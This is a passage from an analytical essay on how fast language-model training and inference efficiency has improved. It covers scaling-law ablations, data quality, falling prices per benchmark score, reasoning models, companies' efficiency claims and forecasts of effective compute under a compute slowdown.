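At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's balance leaves a removable loss of 0.53 and Chinchilla's leaves 0.43. The gain is small at 10^20 FLOP because the two recommendations roughly agree there. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that nobody corrected the mistake sooner partly because it had little effect on loss until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

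The exact gain depends on DeepMind's fitted constants. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, these constants imply about 64 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues cited the same DeepMind paper but used 20 tokens per parameter in their ablations.

### The 3,360-fold total

For the leading models of 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues place at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains since 2012 are:

| Step | Gain | Share (logarithmic) |
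|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two steps together give a 1,309-fold gain, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The split between them is partly a convention, because the 352-fold gain is for a Transformer made less efficient by Kaplan's balance, a recommendation that came three years after the architecture appeared. The Retro Transformers in the experiments did not use that balance.

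The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract still gives that figure. The total later fell only because the scale-dependent part dropped from 2,700-fold to 1,309-fold.

Software's share of progress depends on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software progress could be as low as 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. If Moore's law gives a 45-fold gain over the same eleven years, then on a logarithmic scale software accounts for 44% of the combined progress at 10^16 FLOP and 68% at the 2023 frontier. By these figures, developers of small models have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

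Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the 22,000-fold estimate, which is only 6.5 times larger. But that estimate starts in 2014. Extended back to 2012 at the same rate, it would be 200,000-fold, or about 60 times their total. Their total grows 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the older study.

Close agreement would be weak evidence anyway, because the older study's interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds the agreement suspicious, because the experiments omit improvements that should account for part of the gain, such as those that let models handle long passages. Fogelson, the study's second author, replied to a reader that the findings would matter even if the total were ten times too high or too low. He also said that he and his coauthors do not claim that better data must explain the gap. They measured loss,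 and its relation to what a model can do is poorly understood.

### Progress relative to what?

Suppose developers stopped inventing methods and only trained larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues credit these models with a constant 2-fold gain over ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so algorithmic progress measured against them would be zero. Measured against LSTMs, the same models would show progress of 63% a year, because each is larger than the last and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The fitted exponents imply that training compute must grow about 3.5-fold a year to produce that 63% rise.

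Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how much better the methods are than those developers were already using, and the second is how much extra compute developers would need if they had kept the LSTM. In this example, progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. Someone who took the 63% as the rate at which researchers are inventing better methods would wrongly expect it to continue.

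Statistical studies can make this mistake because they usually assume that a year's progress improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. In their study of 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but say they had too little data to test this.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study to show how much of the algorithmic gain depended on growth in compute. By 2025 the gain was 21,400-fold at the frontier, but it would have been only 155-fold if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain therefore depended on larger training runs. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

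### A long extrapolation from small runs

The largest runs used less than 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means assuming they stay straight over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI calls a similar extrapolation in the first version heroic and points out that the amount of scale dependence might change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller than they measured. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but that test also changes the predicted loss in the range they had measured. The total changed much less when they assumed different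 values, from 1.6 to 2.2, for the loss that no model can remove. In almost every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the calculation. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and other studies using the same tokenizer found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, which supports the Transformer figure of 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale LSTMs, and say better tuning might have given a larger exponent. In their tests, two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size, and a standard technique for preventing overfitting raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they limited the LSTM's training signal to 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder for larger LSTMs to learn from longer passages.

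Other experiments disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers had a steeper line than LSTMs, which matches their own result. They also cite a 2017 study that found no difference in exponent between LSTMs and another recurrent design, and a 2022 translation study that found little difference between Transformers and a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

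A better recurrent network might also remove much of the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute, and that its advantage grows with the length of the text. The comparison with a 2012 LSTM is still valid, since the newer design draws on later research. But the result suggests that the gain came from overcoming particular weaknesses of the old LSTM, and that attention was not the only way to overcome them.

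The constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models may be too low. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain over dense models keeps growing with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, the total is higher than 3,360-fold, and even more of it depends on scale. The example with zero progress against dense Transformers would also no longer hold.

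### A test at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* separates "compute-dependent" improvements, which help mainly in large models, from "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. The researchers added improvements to a small copy of GPT-2 in two sizes and trained every version for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain mainly from how soon each version matched the baseline's final loss.

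| Improvement | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (uses less memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87× | 1.35× |
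| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The first two hurt performance in the smaller model but barely hurt it in the larger one, which fits the idea that they need more compute. But neither produced a gain at either size, so the experiment doesn't show that they become useful. The figures are also inconsistent. Sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.42 in the larger model, well below the baseline's 3.54, so by the paper's definition its gain should be above 1, not the reported 0.96.

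Together, the "compute-independent" improvements gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one, so they may depend on compute. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the decline would continue. In both models, the combined gain was only slightly below the product of the separate gains, a much smaller shortfall than Gundlach and colleagues found.

FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention and needs about as many operations (a gain of about 1x). But it uses the hardware more fully, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

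*Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates the gain from the Transformer using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The smaller of two Transformers was trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and translated at least as well as a system that had used 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain. The larger one matched a combination of several models that had used 52 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues' formulas for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer imply a roughly 90-fold gain at 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The two estimates are fairly close, given that they involve different tasks and that some of the older translation systems were not LSTMs.

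In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the experimenters, suggests that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. This figure isn't a measurement, and it isn't comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, which is a share calculated from logarithms. Josephson also notes that the experiments held the data fixed.

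### Old recipes with new data

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments with data either. They could not compare datasets by loss, because some text is easier to predict. Their 3-fold estimate for data comes from DataComp-LM, a large 2024 comparison of training datasets. Most older web datasets in that study differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, although the study's creators claimed a 10-fold gain for their own new dataset.

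Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer datasets could matter more, and cite an experiment from September 2026 that swapped methods and data much as the SAT time leap challenge swapped solvers and computers. The experimenters took seven published training recipes (each an architecture, an optimizer and their settings) and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and was filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

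They trained combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, they found these gains since 2019:

| What changed | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both | About 15× | 1.57× |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of the two separate gains. The experimenters concluded that recipes and data contribute mostly independently, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute savings, however, overlap a great deal. Multiplying the 3.7-fold saving from recipes by the 12.0-fold saving from data gives 44-fold, about three times the joint gain. The joint gain is only slightly larger than the gain from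 data alone. If recipes and data add points independently, their compute savings multiply only if ten times the compute adds the same number of points with every recipe and dataset.

The experiment begins after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it leaves out the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' total. It also excludes the gain from correcting Kaplan's recommendation, because the experimenters found the best balance of model size and data for every combination. With those two gains excluded, the 3.7-fold gain from recipes is consistent with the small effects of individual improvements in the ablations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise includes a guess that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's balance, better learning algorithms had improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018.

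The choice of datasets and benchmarks affects the result. Training on The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the order. The experimenters carefully tuned only the learning rate, and they ran each of the 49 combinations in their main grid only once.

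### The argument for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Epoch AI credits with the best case for the importance of data, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages. They now process the text heavily and add synthetic text, generated by other models to closely match the tasks they want a model to do. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Architectures have changed much less. Qwen3, for example, uses nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better.

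Such comparisons don't isolate data, because Qwen3 also had more training compute and newer post-training. Synthetic data raises the same accounting problem as distillation. Epoch AI isn't sure that either data or scale-dependent methods fully explain the numbers. In early 2026 it noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but gains from scaling up an existing method cannot.

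As a rough check, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 since 2019 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code and other optimizations, and 8-fold from better data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for a third of the total on these figures, and hardware for 28%. But the split is only illustrative, because the factors are partly guessed and were chosen to multiply to the known total.

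### How the balance may shift in larger models

A small model can store only a little of its training text, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large model may have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), using a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained models for many passes on the unfiltered sample and on each of five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text.

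At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With enough training, it beat all five filtered versions for models of 330 million parameters or more. A model of 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to benefit from most of the extra text. Larger models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. Shuffled text still contains information because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

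These results apply when good text is scarce. A strict filter leaves so little that a large model has to train on the same passages repeatedly, and eventually unseen text of lower quality becomes more useful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, dropping the filter may become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP, about 10,000 times the roughly 10^26 FLOP that Forethought gives for current training runs. Filtering therefore probably still helps today's leading models, although its compute-equivalent gain may be smaller than in the small experiments. The result doesn't apply to adding new text written by experts or other models.

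Small experiments probably understate the value of architecture. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove obstacles that would prevent larger models from working, and that lowering the loss of small models is secondary. For example, QK norm keeps the numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing too large. It barely affects the loss of a small model, but large models can become unstable in training without it. Mixture-of-experts designs have allowed models of about 10 trillion parameters, while the largest dense models have hundreds of billions.

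An ablation at 10^17 FLOP would show a gain of about 1 from QK norm, meaning that it saves almost no compute. At 10^25 FLOP the gain might not be finite, because a model that fails to train without QK norm would not reach the same loss with any amount of extra compute.

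## Prices, serving speed and company figures

Measurements of training compute miss any software that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Users pay for inference, so the price of reaching a given test score is a second place to look for software progress. Prices are also easier to observe than training compute, because companies publish what they charge per token but seldom disclose how they trained a model. The difficulty is that prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with software. Roughly,

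price of an answer = tokens written × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Shorter answers use fewer tokens. Smaller models of equal ability need fewer operations per token, since a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Better chips lower the cost of each operation, and so does better serving software, which runs a model for many users at once and keeps the chips busy. The markup depends on competition and on how much profit or loss a company will accept.

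Suppose a company replaces a model with one that performs equally well and is a third of the size, but writes twice as many tokens per answer. It also moves to chips that cost a third less per operation, and lowers its prices from twice its costs to one and a half times. The price of an answer falls to a third of what it was. The smaller model, even with its longer answers, contributes a factor of 1.5, the chips another 1.5, and the lower markup 1.33.

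### The price of a test score

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured how the lowest cost of reaching a given score has changed since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An earlier study by Epoch AI found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score, but it compared prices per token and so did not account for the longer answers of newer models.

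*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That is more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the average. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold a year on the games.

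Roodman and Bye also say that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computation. This makes sense only if the two rates are compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a price that falls 13-fold a year falls six times as fast as one that falls 1.5-fold a year, and 1.5-fold is close to Epoch AI's estimate for recent chips. Cheaper computation then accounts for about a sixth of the decline, and everything else accounts for the rest, which is 8.5-fold a year.

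Some of that remainder is probably profit. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors catch up. If the premium has mostly gone after two years, the later rate is a better guide to costs, and dividing it by 1.5 to account for cheaper computation leaves about 3-fold a year. But the slowdown could also mean that the easiest software savings come first.

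In a comment on the summary, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in prices. But a subsidy would make prices fall faster than costs only if it were growing. If companies always charged half their costs, for example, prices and costs would fall at the same rate.

A price index for the whole market falls much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices with estimates of the models' capabilities based on 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1- to 2.4-fold. Companies rarely cut the prices of existing models and instead released better ones at similar prices. An index that follows each model's own price therefore falls by only 7% a year.

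Zhu's 1.7-fold figure is barely higher than the improvement in chips, but it measures something different from Roodman's 13-fold figure. Roodman tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu estimates how prices changed across all the models on sale, many of which are poor value. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish any decline. That test can neither confirm nor refute Roodman's figure, because its token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

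### Removing chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the software. They took the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark from Epoch AI, and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

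log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and t is the time in years. The yearly fall in price at a constant score is e^(−β₂).

The main analysis includes a model only if no earlier model was both cheaper and better. Among these models, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On a third test, which involves fixing software bugs, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a rise in price to a 32-fold fall.

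To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that serve the same open model compete on price, so they should charge little more than their costs. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues then assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 30% a year, and multiplied by 0.7:

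4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2

They attribute this 3.2-fold yearly gain to algorithmic progress, by which they mean every technical improvement except hardware. The same steps divide up the whole decline:

| Yearly fall in price (share, logarithmic) | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Due to competition (all models ÷ open models) | 1.15× (9%) | 2.5× (37%) |
| Due to cheaper chips | 1.43× (21%) | 1.43× (15%) |
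| Due to algorithms | 3.2× (70%) | 3.3× (48%) |

Multiplying by 0.7 is a small mistake. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which lowers the cost of computation by 23%, not 30%. The correct figure is 4.6 ÷ 1.3, or 3.5-fold. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49× a year, it would be 3.1-fold. Both corrections are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the interval around 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

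The estimates in the competition row are harder to believe. A company charges the same price per token whichever test a customer runs, so falling margins should lower the cost of both tests by similar amounts, but the estimates are 1.15-fold for one and 2.5-fold for the other. Much of the gap on AIME may instead reflect faster technical progress in mathematics by the developers of closed models, or it may be noise.

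The selection of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than chips improved. On AIME it fell 2.7-fold, or 1.9-fold after they adjusted for hardware. They argue that developers also design models for speed and other abilities, so a model that looks like poor value on one test isn't evidence of slow progress. That is reasonable, but their selection rule also makes prices seem to fall faster. It drops a poor model from 2025 if an earlier model was both better and cheaper, but is more likely to keep an equally poor model from early 2024 because few models came before it.

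The yearly fall in prices also varied with model ability, from 1.7-fold for models with the lowest GPQA Diamond scores to 31-fold for those with the highest.

Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate of 3-fold a year by citing measurements of energy use that showed a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it amounts to about 1.8-fold a year, well below their estimate.

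*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the 3-fold rate and attributes it mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their output, and a small model eventually reaches a score that used to require a large one. Distillation exaggerates progress in training, but the small model does cost less to run. That saving still depends on someone having paid to train the large model.

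Models can also learn to give shorter answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so an index of token prices would have shown a rise despite the saving.

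### Memory and serving software

Gundlach and colleagues measured hardware progress by arithmetic per dollar, but inference also depends heavily on memory. A chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, and this often limits its speed. If memory and the links between chips improved faster than arithmetic, the 3-fold estimate for software includes some hardware progress.

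Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, which suggests how large this effect might be. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so dividing one by the other cancels it out. The average chip's usefulness for agents therefore grew by a factor about 1.8 times that of its arithmetic speed. On a logarithmic scale, arithmetic speed and the number of chips account for 63% of the growth in capacity to run agents, and other hardware features account for 37%.

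Li's index compares chips, and he combined it with chip sales data. The gap between 4.6 and 2.6 is therefore a difference between two measures of hardware, and none of that 37% is evidence of better software.

If arithmetic per dollar understated hardware progress by the same factor of 1.8 in 2024 and 2025, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for software would fall to 4.6 ÷ (1.3 × 1.8), or about 2-fold a year. This is only an illustration, because Li's figures cover a later year and work by agents, which puts more strain on memory than a multiple-choice test does, and because chips with more memory also cost more.

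Better hardware for agents is of little use without software to match. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each starting from the same long history of instructions, files and earlier results. A chip can save its intermediate calculations for that history instead of repeating them. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calls agentic inference "inherently a systems problem" because of the work this creates. The serving software has to send each conversation to a machine that already holds its saved calculations, move them quickly between chips, and shift them to slower memory when the fast memory fills up. Extra memory and faster links allow more reuse, but how much happens depends on the software, so part of the gain comes from the interaction between hardware and software. Reuse also reduces the number of operations needed for each answer, so it counts as software progress even by the strict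 definition.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. Extra training taught it to work through a problem in many steps before answering, and it scored far higher on mathematics and science than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of earlier GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times what GPT-4o had used. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the gains were equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

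Reasoning models also write much more. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second is the first with reasoning training added. With extended thinking switched off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. Ho and Berg attribute a roughly 3-fold compute-equivalent gain to the training, which also came with longer answers, and another gain of roughly 3-fold to the longer thinking.

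A reasoning model therefore saves money on training and spends more on each answer. Suppose, with invented prices, that a developer has a $100 million model whose answers cost 0.1 cents each. It could get a better model by spending ten times as much on training. If it increased size and data equally, the new model would have about three times as many parameters and cost about 0.32 cents per answer. Or the developer could add reasoning to the original model for very little and match the larger model's scores with answers 30 times as long, at 3 cents each. Reasoning saves about $900 million in training and costs an extra 2.7 cents per answer, so it is cheaper until users have asked about 34 billion questions.

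Measuring software progress by training compute includes the tenfold saving but not the longer answers. If progress is measured by the price of a given score instead, the same invention may look like no progress when it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. When they held the cost of running the test constant, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast. On the other two tests, higher spending made much less difference.

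Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to work with, some test questions may have been in the training data, and OpenAI has not said exactly which model o1 came from. Their curve also does not account for other improvements in pre-training between one GPT model and the next, which probably makes the estimate too low. The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and one of the smallest gains was on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics benefits most, perhaps because a computer can check the answers during training.

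### What companies report

Developers know how much compute they use and have tested their methods at full scale, so they could measure software progress better than any outsider, but they mostly publish just a headline number.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that his team had found in 2020 that better methods reduced the cost of a given result by about 1.68-fold a year. He guessed that "the number today is maybe ~4x/year". In the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he wrote that companies regularly find small improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. He named none of these improvements and gave no data. His company's value also depends on investors expecting rapid progress.

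It isn't clear whether Amodei's 4-fold figure covers only software. He said new hardware has the same effect as better methods, and he complained that the 2020 figure left out hardware and efficiency. If his new figure includes hardware, and chips improve by 1.3× to 1.5× per dollar each year, then software accounts for about 3-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests there is another form of double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then builds a larger cluster on which utilization drops to 40%. If its engineers restore utilization to 60%, training is 1.5 times faster than it would have been at 40%, but utilization is no better than before the expansion. Multiplying that 1.5 by the full growth in the company's computing power counts the same gain twice.

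OpenAI has published measurements, but not the ones needed here. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the loss of its base models, which have had only pre-training, on computer code they had not seen in training. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. The newer models predict the code better, which is good evidence that pre-training is still improving. OpenAI has an interest in showing this, since it spends heavily on large training runs.

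The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that version, readers can't separate the effect of better software from the effect of more spending. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, a 20% fall in avoidable loss could come from ten times the compute with the old methods, or from the same compute with methods ten times as efficient. It could also come from putting more code in the training data, which would lower the loss on code without improving the model as much elsewhere.

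The most detailed claim comes from Magic, a much smaller company that builds coding models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic's method needs less than a tenth of the compute of leading open-weight models. Magic trained its own models at several sizes, fitted a scaling law to their losses, and calculated how much compute its method would need to match each open-weight model. It measured loss per byte of text so that different ways of splitting text into tokens would not affect the comparison.

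| Magic's claimed gain over | Private code | Recent research papers | Solutions to math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29× | 24× | 72× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Kimi K2 | 31× | 41× | 58× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

These figures compare methods in use at about the same time, so they don't measure rates of progress. The gap with the best competitors is smaller than the table suggests. Magic cites figures implying that two newer models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Dividing the gains in the Kimi K2 row by those factors gives a 9- to 23-fold gain over the newer models.

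Part of the advantage comes from Magic's choice of training text. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, its gain was 120-fold on computer science papers but 21-fold on mathematics papers, and its method did worse in areas it had deliberately neglected, such as local news. A developer building a general-purpose model could not copy that part of the gain. DeepSeek and the others may also have trained smaller models on more text than was efficient, to make them cheaper to run. Magic's comparison would count that extra training as waste.

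Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data and had another company, Fireworks, verify the rivals' results. But the test sets are private, and Magic attributes its gain to "tens of changes" in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data without saying how much each contributed. The company has far fewer chips than its largest competitors, so it needs investors and recruits to believe that efficiency can make up the difference.

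## Forecasts when computing power grows or slows

Forecasters use the rate of software progress to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. They project how much compute the largest training runs will use, and multiply it by the expected gain in software efficiency to get effective compute. They then estimate what a model trained with that much effective compute could do, for example by extending a trend in test scores. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson writes the calculation as

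effective compute = software efficiency × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent on the largest run)

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that training compute grows 4.5× a year and software efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Adding an informal estimate from Anthropic for better post-training raises this to more than 30-fold. They estimate that the improvement in ability from GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, to GPT-4, which could answer questions about law and science, took at most a million-fold increase in effective compute. At 30-fold a year, another million-fold increase would take about four years.

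Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows 5× a year, with an interval of 4× to 6×. Its best guess for software progress, 10× a year, is much less certain, with an interval of 2× to 50×. At these central estimates, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and takes 3.5 years to increase a million-fold. That time ranges only from 3.4 to 3.7 years across the interval for compute growth, but from 2.5 to 6 years across the interval for software progress.

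### Limits on compute growth

Developers may not be able to increase training compute fivefold every year for much longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. The record for a single site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two larger sites should then bring the record back to its trend. A developer could also link several sites to train one model, though few do so today.

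The total supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with about 6× in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Leading developers' use of compute can grow faster than the world's total supply for a while. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most resources probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at half and their use grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within about 18 months.

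Longer training runs are another source of growth in training compute that may end soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5× to about 2.9× a year. If runs have lengthened by only 1.4× a year since 2020, as Epoch AI estimates, growth would fall to 3.6× a year.

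Money may also become a constraint. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building.

### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training compute grows 4-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 56% of that growth. If growth in training compute then falls to 1.5-fold a year and software progress is unaffected, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

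But some software improvements, such as the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, give larger efficiency gains at larger scales. Suppose part of the efficiency gain grows with training compute C as C^0.4. When compute grew 4-fold a year, that part contributed 4^0.4, or 1.74-fold, and the rest contributed 1.72-fold. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the scale-dependent part falls to 1.5^0.4, or 1.18-fold. With the rest still at 1.72-fold, efficiency grows 2.0-fold a year and effective compute grows 3.0-fold.

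| Invented case | Compute | Software efficiency | Effective compute | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 2.8 |
| Software unaffected | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Part of the software gain depends on compute | 1.5× | 2.0× | 3.0× | 6.2 |
| All of the software gain depends on compute | 1.5× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 9.5 |

Compute's past share is 56% in every case, but the time needed for a 1,000-fold gain after the slowdown varies by a factor of two. The past share alone is therefore not enough to forecast how much a slowdown would delay progress.

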